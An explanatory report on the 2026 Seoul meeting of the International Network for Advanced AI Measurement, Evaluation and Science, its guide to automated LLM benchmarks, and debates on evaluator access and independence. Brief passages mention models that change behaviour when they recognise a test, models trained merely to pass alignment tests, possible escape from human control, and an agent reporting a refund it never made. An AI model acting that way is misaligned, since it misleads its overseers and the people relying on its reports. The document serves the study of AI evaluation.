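# The 2026 Seoul meeting of the international AI measurement network and its guidance on testing AI models

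## The Network and what happened in Seoul

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI and try to agree on how to test it. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several take part through specialised institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. The UK coordinates the Network in 2026.

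In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, on the margins of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Nearly everything public about the meeting comes from UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a short report dated 23 July. Industry leaders and civil society organisations joined the members. The members showed evaluation tools, including UK AISI's newly released Engineering Playbook, discussed problems they had met in testing AI agents, and mapped out current and future best practices. The Network completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at the time of the meeting. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI they did not build.

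UK AISI did not give the day, venue or host of the meeting, and it named none of the outside participants. No agenda or minutes appear to be public. ICML ran from 6 to 11 July, according to AIhub (2026), a site that covers AI research, so the Network probably met in or near that week. The missing list of participants is a more serious gap than the missing date, because outsiders cannot tell whether the meeting included the companies whose models the members test.

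South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the research institute ETRI organised a separate conference in Seoul that week, which is easy to mistake for the Network's meeting. It took place in the Gangnam district on 7 and 8 July, with Microsoft and Google among the partners. The event listing, Luma's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* (2026), does not mention the Network. Nothing public connects the two events, though some people may well have gone to both.

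### Evaluations, models, systems and agents

The Network defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that an evaluator presents to a model. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a language model handles graduate-level science. She gives the model 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and a short program compares its answers with an answer key. Each question is a test item. The model gets 83 right, so its score is 83%. This is an automated evaluation because no person judges the individual answers.

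Random guessing would get about 25 of the 100 questions right, so luck does not explain a score of 83, but it is less clear what the score measures. The model may have reproduced answers from its training data, or the questions may reward memory more than reasoning. The same model may also get 80 on a second run, because language models do not always produce the same output from the same input. Much of the guide is about such doubts.

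Many questions, such as "explain why this experiment failed", have no single right answer. For these, the evaluator writes a marking scheme, or rubric, and often has a second language model, called an LLM judge, apply it. Evaluators often use a benchmark instead of writing their own questions. A benchmark is a ready-made evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring that many parties can run. The guide covers only benchmarks.

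All of this concerns the model, but few people use a model on its own. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the AI system to the complete product around it. For example, a company that builds a customer-service chatbot takes a model and adds its own documents for the model to consult, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps tools such as access to an order database.

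The Network defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, makes repeated decisions in a loop, and determines for itself how to reach a goal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute places AI systems on a spectrum, from simple question-and-answer chatbots to agents that work with hardly any human oversight, so there is no sharp line at which a system becomes an agent.

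The Singaporean institute uses refunds to show how the same weakness changes from model to chatbot to agent. A model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot built on that model may invent a refund policy. An agent with access to the payment system may pay out the wrong refund, or report a refund that it never made. The 100 science questions would not catch any of the three refund failures. To find them, an evaluator has to recreate the setting in which the chatbot or agent works and, for the agent, follow a whole sequence of actions.

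### From the Seoul Statement to San Diego

The idea of the Network also goes back to Seoul. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Statement of Intent. They announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). They commended the AI safety institutes that some governments had begun to set up and wanted the institutes' technical methods to complement one another and work together.

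The statement did not commit its signatories to any specific action. The leaders wrote that their cooperation "may include" sharing information about what models can do and where they fail, monitoring harms and incidents, and building evaluations and datasets together. The signatories do not exactly match the later membership. Germany and Italy signed but have no seats of their own, although the European Union has one. Kenya, which did not sign, is a member.

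The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) describes a programme with three tracks. The first covered AI-generated content, including ways to make its origin visible and to prevent illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse. The second covered testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run. The institutes had prepared a prototype of a joint test for this track. In the third, on risk assessment, members were to endorse a joint statement, coordinated by the EU AI Office with the UK, that listed six requirements for a sound assessment. They included transparency and reproducibility, which both reappeared in the Network's later work on evaluation.

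By the following summer the members had moved on to testing agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) introduces a joint exercise led by the UK, Singapore and Japan. The department elsewhere described it as the Network's third joint exercise, with two strands. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The findings came out in July 2025 to inform discussions at that year's ICML, together with a research agenda on AI-generated content led by Australia and Canada.

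The members met in Canada that same month, while their governments were diverging on AI policy. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of the South Korean institute, described the outcome to the regulatory news service MLex. Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that the members had agreed to keep working together on safety research despite their differences. The UK would take over the leadership from the United States after November. Some members opposed a proposal to rename the group, made after the UK and the US had rebranded their own institutes, and it did not pass.

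In October, Kim told Yoo (2025) that the institutes' attention was moving from hypothetical threats posed by foundation models towards malicious uses of AI (*Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He also expected the UK to co-host the next meeting, in San Diego.

That meeting took place in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, another major AI research conference. According to NIST (2026), US CAISI hosted it, and the guests included people from industry and technical organisations. The network also adopted a revised version of the name that had failed to pass in the summer. On 9 December, ministers announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that the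 UK was its Network Coordinator. (Members shorten the new name to NAAIMES or AAIMES.) Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, that the main purpose was to align the group's priorities with a fast-changing field, though the loss of the word "safety" drew comment.

### The February 2026 statement

In February 2026, two months after the San Diego talks, UK AISI published the main points in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The paper lists eight areas where the members agreed and five questions that they and the industry participants had no answer to.

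The members agreed that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before building or running it, and then fit the test to that purpose. They should try to bring out a model's best performance if they want to know the most it can do, and test it under ordinary conditions if they want to know how it will do in ordinary use. Every evaluation should include some quality checks, even when resources are limited. The example in the statement is reading transcripts, the records of the model's inputs and outputs. Results should also be valid, which for the members means that evaluators state how uncertain a score is and design tests with real conditions of use in mind. Evaluators should also consider testing in more than one language and culture, because a model's safeguards may work differently across them.

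The remaining areas of agreement are about reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work. They should describe each evaluation separately, including the adjustments they made to get the model to perform. They should also explain the main findings in words a policymaker can follow, without omitting the technical detail.

Few evaluators would object to any of this, and an evaluator could accept all eight points and still not know how many tests to run or how much of the result to publish. NIST, for its part, called the consensus "preliminary". The open questions are closer to the decisions that evaluators have to make:

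1. Should an evaluation rest on a risk model, that is, an account of how the ability or property under test could lead to harm in the world?
2. What should evaluators do first when money, staff and time are short, including in capability elicitation, the work of adjusting prompts and settings so that a test shows what a model can do?
3. Which details should evaluators share, and which should they hold back because others could use them to reproduce a dangerous capability?
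4. How flexible should templates for evaluation reports be, when the evaluations themselves vary so much?
5. How should evaluators test whole AI systems and not just models?

The disagreement is deeper on some of the five than on others. Everyone accepted that AI systems need testing, for example, but they had no settled method. The doubt about risk models was more basic, since some participants pointed out that an evaluation does not always measure a risk. Running a public benchmark may simply compare models.

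UK AISI announced that the members would meet again at the India AI Impact Summit to compare lessons, test their approaches against real uses and agree on priorities. NIST also expected the discussions to continue in India, and said US CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in them. No account of what the Network did at the summit appears to be public. UK AISI also announced that the UK would lead the work of turning the shared principles into more detailed guidance later in the year, and that guidance came out in July.

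In between, on 25 May 2026, the Australian Department of Industry (2026) published an overview of a memorandum of understanding in which Australia and the UK agreed, among other things, to support the Network's work. The Australian government was still setting up its AI Safety Institute at the time. The Network's members are at very different stages, and a shared guide is presumably more useful to a new institute than to one that has tested models for years.

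### What the members published in July

The earliest known date for any of the July texts is 8 July, during ICML. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published its post on testing systems that day, addressing the fifth open question. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the same date for its post on the third question, *What information should AI evaluators share?* Both posts belong to a series by Network members. The French member, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), wrote for the series on the second question, what to prioritise when resources are limited.

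On 23 July UK AISI published its report of the Seoul meeting, with a link to the guide and summaries of the Singaporean, Canadian and French posts. The report omits another contributor to the series, the Safety Unit of the EU AI Office. The Canadian AI Safety Institute names the unit and refers readers to its post on the opportunities or risks that an evaluation tests for, so the European post seems to address the first question, on risk models. UK AISI did not explain the omission. The European text may simply not have been ready, or someone may have overlooked it. But a reader who relied only on UK AISI's report would conclude that no member had addressed risk models.

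Members have written texts dedicated to four of the five questions, counting the European post. The exception is the question about report templates, which the Canadian institute mentions in passing. It expects templates to become more common and wants them to stay flexible.

Each post gives the view of one institute, while the guide was published in the name of the whole Network. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a notice of 24 July, presents the guide to an Australian audience. According to the department, Australia contributed through its new AI Safety Institute, which had therefore taken part in international work within two months of the memorandum that described it as unfinished. The department recommends the guide to third-party evaluators and to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

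The Network based the guide on existing documents, chiefly NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests that the US agency NIST released for public comment early in 2026. The Network meant to complement that draft with advice more specific to third-party evaluators, for instance on capability elicitation. The guide often refers readers to the NIST draft for further detail.

### Agents come next

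UK AISI wrote that after Seoul the members will agree on further best practices, "with particular attention given to agentic capabilities". Agents are the largest gap in the first guide. The Network left them out of its scope, explaining that many of the same practices apply but that agents raise problems of their own. Evaluators have to check how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task. The software around the model, which manages its tools and its memory of earlier steps, can change the result. The agent also needs a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can run code without affecting real systems. For now the Network refers evaluators to other groups' work on these points, including the NIST draft and a protocol by the American evaluation group METR. It said only that it "may" cover such areas in future publications, so UK AISI's announcement is the firmer commitment,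 though it gives no date.

The members had run their joint exercise on agents a year before the guide appeared. Singapore and South Korea have also tested agentic systems together, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute mentions in its post. However, the Network lacks a common text that an outside evaluator could follow.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a second guide or of another meeting of all ten members. Two members, the Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, separately held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 of their researchers and engineers, according to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

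Its subject matter overlaps with the Network's. On the first day, the South Korean side presented its policy research and its evaluations of models and systems, and the Japanese side presented trials of safety evaluation in fields such as healthcare and robotics. On the second day, the Japanese institute explained JAI-Trust, a project to build benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. The project has eight working groups, including one on agents. The two sides then discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures, which is the last of the eight areas of agreement in the February statement. The South Korean side also introduced its work on attacking models through images and sound as well as text. The stated aim was to build a basis for continued exchange, and 春夏冬 found no signed agreement or joint plan in the Japanese institute's announcement.

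## What governments and outside evaluators want from shared testing practice

All ten members of the Network want common testing methods, but for different reasons. The British and Australian governments expect good tests to make people more willing to use AI. The American government wants international practice to serve American interests. EU law requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, so EU officials must be able to tell a sound evaluation from a poor one. Many evaluators and civil society groups first ask whether AI companies will give outsiders enough access, and whether those outsiders are really independent.

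### Trust and adoption

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI product. It cannot examine the underlying model, so it relies on the seller's word or on an outside test. If one evaluator reports 83% and another 71%, the hospital cannot tell whether the questions differed, the model changed or one evaluator wrote better prompts. UK AISI expects results to be easier to compare once experienced institutes agree on a method. Buyers would then have more reason to trust the results and use the product. When the UK government announced the Network's new name, it linked public trust in AI to jobs, innovation and business growth. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the mission as making trust "the foundation of progress".

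The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the guide to help third-party evaluators support "trusted adoption", and expects businesses and governments to need such evaluators even outside the ten member jurisdictions. One of the guide's examples is a hiring tool. Some employers mostly want to avoid missing strong candidates, while others want to filter out weak ones, so the evaluator should choose a measure that fits the client's aim. Australia recommended the guide with similar users in mind.

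According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, tests that vary little between countries also let companies work across borders more cheaply and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Some countries may still make evaluations mandatory while others leave them voluntary.

The weak point is the assumption that testing leads to adoption. The Network wrote that businesses and governments need evaluators to assess "how to best adopt AI", which skips the question of whether to adopt it. A sound test will sometimes show that a product is unfit for its purpose, and trust in that product should then fall. Common methods are still worth having, because they would help the hospital refuse a product as much as buy one. But evaluators who see their job as supporting adoption may find it harder to report poor results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute chose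 the more neutral aim of informed decisions and "meaningful oversight" for evaluation reports.

### American interests

US CAISI wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to its statement in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (13 February 2026). Its work in the Network follows the US government's AI Action Plan and a June 2025 instruction from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

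The strongest version of the argument is that someone will decide how the world measures AI, and if the United States and its partners do not, governments with less regard for open societies may. American companies also build many of the leading models, so they gain if foreign evaluators use methods the companies already know. Voluntary standards written with industry are less likely to include impractical requirements.

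By this measure the American effort has gone well. NIST noted that the February consensus reflected much of US CAISI's work, including the draft on benchmark tests that became the main basis of the guide. So far the guide's content gives other members little reason to worry that they are adopting an American document under an international name. The advice to use enough test questions or to document changes to a prompt does not seem to reflect any particular country's values. Conflicts would probably appear sooner in tests of political bias or of what a model should refuse, and the Network has published no shared guidance on either.

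### Evaluations that can support a law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) quotes this duty and explains why it is difficult to apply. Policymakers would like to rely on evaluations that experts agree on, but experts would first have to settle which evaluations are valid and reliable enough, and what they cost to run. In doing so, they might also find gaps, for instance if they could not agree on any test of biological risks.

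The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, describes one way to meet the duty. Independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from companies and civil society. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. The chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this would cover about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it. The chapter does not apply to a firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model.

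Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and go through the steps again. The analysis includes risk modelling, and the model evaluations that feed into it have to meet three requirements in the Code's Appendix 3, which the Network lists in a footnote to its guide:

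- Internal validity means that the result is sound within the test itself. A score lacks it if, for example, a fault in the grading program marks correct answers as wrong.
- External validity means that the result also holds under real conditions of use.
- Reproducibility means that another evaluator who follows the same steps gets much the same result.

The guide fits the Code less closely than the footnote makes it seem. Signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, for instance whenever training reaches a certain amount of computing power. These do not have to meet Appendix 3, and the drafters' example is an automated evaluation, the kind the guide covers. A company may still use automated benchmarks in a full assessment, where the three requirements apply, but the guide provides only part of what the EU needs for that more demanding work.

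The EU also has to decide whose evaluations to believe. On 15 July 2026, four days after ICML ended, the EU AI Office presented 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, an evaluator should know the subject area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and have the skills to test for systemic risks. The company whose model is being tested should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over the evaluator. The 19 organisations were broadly positive about the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office described the report as its current view, which may change.

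Such a score would go well beyond the guide, in which the Network advises evaluators on how to test but does not address who is qualified to do it. It may also be awkward to apply, because people often learn to test the most advanced models by working for or with the companies that build them. The best-qualified evaluators may therefore not be the most independent.

### Access and independence

Third-party evaluators usually test a model on terms its developer sets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outsiders often get limited access and information, and only days to do the work. Even UK AISI, a government institute with an established testing programme, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Apollo Research, a private evaluator.

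Poor access can make test results wrong or unreliable. An evaluator who can only use the public version of a model may conclude that it lacks an ability that its safety filters are hiding. Limits on requests may leave the evaluator with too few runs for a reliable statistic. More time lets evaluators repeat tests and find errors in their own software, which also protects companies from exaggerated findings.

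The EU's Code requires companies to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define this concretely. The term can refer to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues propose three corresponding access levels.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can question the model and read its answers; minimal information about it | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
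| AL2 | Can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities of possible next words; substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings, including the ability to train it further; comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the test results | More innovative processes |

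Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around a model's safeguards. One who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, can probably keep these risks manageable. They concede that some technical tools for secure access are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

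In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for "embedding" outside evaluators, that is, letting them work inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. They set five conditions:

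1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Companies should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be able to speak to the company's board directly and to publish, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
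4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation over unflattering results, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Their access should equal that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. It should include the systems and tools that the company's own senior risk assessors use, and private conversations with staff.

The signatories want outsiders to examine training, safeguards and serious incidents as well as models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise proposed third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A benchmark score reveals little about whether a company follows its own safety procedures, so a guide to benchmarks cannot replace this kind of inspection.

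The signatories named AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, as one example of how to put such conditions into rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found large gaps in it. The check on an evaluator's employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator has to disclose that a competitor owns it, but the standard does not expressly bar the competitor from controlling it. His hardest objection is that an evaluator who hopes to be given access again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody pays for a good result. The letter's fourth condition is meant to prevent retaliation, but a company can choose someone else next time, and it would be hard to prove why. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will lead to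 meaningful oversight.

Disclosure rules cannot remove this incentive. To remove it, someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator, or the company would have to admit even evaluators it dislikes. The AI Office's scoring system could be a step in that direction if companies had to choose from evaluators with high scores, but the AI Office has not announced such a rule.

### Access is not evidence

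Even if companies met all five conditions, evaluators could look at everything and still learn little without good tests. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this concern, starting from the companies' promises of access and discussing how to make the results useful.

The problem is worst for the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself has to be open, because outsiders cannot work out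 better standards from an auditor's verdict alone.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, accepts much of the case for outside assessment. In its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy wrote that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise than an internal review. They added that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on the main risks.

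*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), by the same three authors, warns that a badly designed system might miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than it protects the public. The paper's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Although the audits had legal force, the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

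These arguments suggest that work on testing methods need not wait for access to models. Evaluators need both, and progress on one makes the other more useful. The Network is working on methods, which governments can improve without the companies' consent.

### Agreement among experts outside government

Groups outside government are also trying to write down good practice. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that one such group, Evals-Consensus, launched its first guidance that month. The group used a public consultation and a Delphi study, in which organisers survey a panel of experts, show them how the whole panel answered and then ask again. The experts can change their minds without defending a position in front of colleagues, and the organisers learn which disagreements persist.

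The study seems to have grown out of a systematic review of evaluation practices in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). The reviewers collected practices described as useful in the research literature and arranged them in a single framework, which then went to experts for a Delphi study on consensus standards. At least two reviewers worked on each step to limit personal bias. They acknowledged that their method favours highly cited work and may underrepresent newer or marginal views. This matters for the outcome, since a panel can agree on a practice simply because it is familiar. Expert agreement is good evidence that a practice is workable, but weaker evidence that it produces correct results.

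The resulting guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a statement in support. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, David Manheim, the head of methodology, discussed the failures that prompted the project, including unclear reports, models trained to pass a particular test, and models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

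The Evals-Consensus guidance has a wider scope than the Network's guide, which does not cover how to build an evaluation. Members of the Network answer to governments, while anyone could comment in the Evals-Consensus consultation. An evaluator looking for good practice can now choose from at least these two texts and the NIST draft. The evaluator can be fairly confident in advice that the texts share, but no one has the authority to decide which to follow when they differ.

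### Whether the new name narrowed the mission

There is some evidence that the Network dropped some of its work when it dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. In July 2025 the Australian Department of Industry wrote that the members had met to advance "AI safety science". In the British announcement of the new name, the word "safety" appears only as part of the old name, and it does not appear at all in US CAISI's statement two months later.

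The guide itself is stronger evidence than any choice of words. The Network excluded several kinds of evaluation that bear most directly on danger, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person carry out a task compared with, say, an internet search. It also left out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator can follow the whole guide without learning what score should cause concern.

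CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, takes the opposite view. Its *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* treats the earlier focus on "institutional safety frameworks" as narrower than the new emphasis, which covers both capabilities and risks. Several facts support this. The members were running joint tests before they changed the name. They still work on dangerous uses, since the Canadian post discusses tests of chemical, biological and cyber capabilities that evaluators should not publish in full. Australia also named its new body an AI Safety Institute, so at least one member saw no need to avoid the word "safety".

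Both readings are partly right. The Network's work can now serve more purposes, and a company choosing between two models for a call centre can use its guide. But its shared publications have become narrower. The programme of its first meeting in 2024 included a joint statement on risk assessment, while the February 2026 statement and the guide are about how to measure. The exclusions may be temporary. The Network's promised work on agents will be better evidence of whether they are than its name, particularly if the members decide to examine what agents tend to do as well as what they can do.

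### Whether voluntary guidance matters

The guide is voluntary and gives evaluators no right of access. A sceptic could argue that it will mostly help people who already test carefully, and that careless evaluators will ignore it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, observe that the companies that sell AI also play a large part in designing and promoting evaluations. Policymakers then invoke those evaluations as if they were standards, which people expect to result from expertise, deliberation and consensus. A voluntary guide could make this problem worse by lending official respectability to a test that a company chose because its model does well on it.

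In its guide, the Network asks evaluators to document what a benchmark measures and justify choosing it, so readers of the report could at least see when the choice was a convenient one. Evaluators can run public benchmarks on released models without special permission, so much of the advice is useful even to people to whom the companies would never give special access.

Guidance can also carry legal weight without being law. When a statute refers to the "state of the art", someone has to establish what that is, and a document agreed by ten jurisdictions is an obvious place to look. The EU's Code leaves room for this, since its signatories recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards covering the same ground. The guide is not a formal standard and covers only automated tests, so it could support an argument about good practice but not settle one. Demand for such documents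 is likely to grow. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A legislature that requires audits without defining what makes one competent could repeat New York's experience.

Voluntary guidance seems worth having, mainly because institutions with more power than the Network can use it. It can improve the tests that evaluators are already free to run, but it cannot make companies give evaluators access or act on bad results.

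There is little sign that anyone uses the guide. The Australian government recommends it, but as of early December 2026 no evaluator, company or regulator appears to have announced that they follow it. AEF-1 has early adopters, and the AI Evaluator Forum points to work by the evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio. However, AEF-1 has had longer to gain adopters, since it dates from 2025 and the guide was less than five months old. Use of the guide would also be hard to detect, because much of its advice overlaps with the NIST draft and an evaluator who followed either one might produce much the same report.

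## Agreed practice on deciding what to measure

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide for third-party evaluators who run existing automated evaluations. Most of these are capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs certain tasks. The Network started with automated evaluations because new evaluators will probably run them before most other kinds. Automated evaluations can grade many answers and apply the same standard to every model.

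### What the guide leaves out

Besides the building of evaluations and the interpretation of results, the Network excluded six kinds of evaluation:

- Red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find weaknesses. The exclusion extends to automated versions, such as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.
- Tests of AI agents.
- Expert assessment, in which specialists judge whether an AI system can do professional work.
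- Propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.
- Human uplift studies.
- Open-world evaluations, an emerging field that the Network does not define.

The Network suggests combining automated tests with these other kinds in a "layered" approach. An evaluator who runs only capability tests can miss unsafe behavior. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of a specific capability. One of its examples is a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. A model could get a perfect score on a pharmacology test and still answer in a way that makes an overdose more likely.

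NIST has begun to cover some of the missing subjects. In August 2026 it released a draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A draft on uplift followed on 24 November and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. US CAISI is now called NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. If the Network extends its guidance to these subjects, it may again start from an American draft.

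### From a purpose to a construct

Suppose a broadband company hires an evaluator to test whether a language model can answer its customers' questions. The Network advises starting with the reason for the test, because every later choice depends on it. The evaluator would need to know whether the model will draft replies for staff to check or answer customers by itself. Researchers at Princeton University make this distinction in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), arguing that an AI agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. In this example, the company has to choose one of three models to answer customers directly.

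Next she defines the measurement construct, the ability or property that the test should measure. "Customer service" is too vague. A usable definition might be that the model, given the company's contract terms and a customer's written question, answers correctly under those terms and indicates when they do not settle the matter. She also writes down what the definition excludes, such as phone calls, changes to accounts and questions in other languages. The Network wants evaluators to do this in advance, because an evaluator who has already seen the scores can easily adjust the definition to fit whatever the test measured. The definition also limits what she can claim later, so a good result would not entitle the company to say that the model handles complaints well.

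Then she looks for separate abilities inside the construct. To answer a customer who asks "Can I cancel next week without paying a fee?", a model must understand the question, find the right clause, work out the dates and write a clear reply. If it fails, a single score will not show which of these went wrong. The Network recommends measuring such components separately, or at least making sure that one does not distort the measurement of another.

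The well-known benchmark GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school maths word problems, and its creators offered it as a test of reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. The creators gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count against its reasoning. Bean and colleagues would build that correction into the benchmark, because otherwise evaluators with different set-ups will get different scores. They would also assess how much of the difficulty comes from reading and how much from logic.

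Finally, she has to justify the link between the test and the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures what its users say it measures. In a typical mismatch described by NIST, people claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only how often it got maths problems right. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) check such a link by asking whether problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad capture all the components of reasoning, and only those.

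A general knowledge benchmark fails both halves of that check for the broadband company. Suppose one of the three models scores 92% on multiple-choice questions about history, law and science. None of the questions is about the company's terms, and a model that knows the usual rules for broadband contracts might even do worse with customers if it answers from memory and overlooks an unusual clause. The model also never has to write a reply, and it can guess when it does not know the answer. If it guessed when replying to a customer, it could invent a cancellation fee. The score also rewards knowledge of history, which the company does not need.

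### Choosing a benchmark

The Network advises most evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, many of which are included in free testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. For each candidate benchmark, evaluators document what it is meant to measure and how well the available evidence shows that it does. They also note whether it measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some later outcome that matters to the client.

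No public benchmark is likely to contain this company's contract terms. The nearest match may be one in which models answer questions about a document they have just received. Such a benchmark measures something related to the construct, so she needs evidence for the connection. She could ask experienced service staff to compare its questions with real ones from customers. If they see little resemblance, she should not use the benchmark. The guide does not cover the alternative, which is writing her own test. This limit is awkward because an evaluator who defines a construct more precisely is less likely to find a ready-made test for it.

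The Network recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Agents sometimes lost marks for correct answers, which made them look overconfident when they were rightly sure. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent scored better on predicting its own success. Inspection also shows whether the questions are typical. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger ones.

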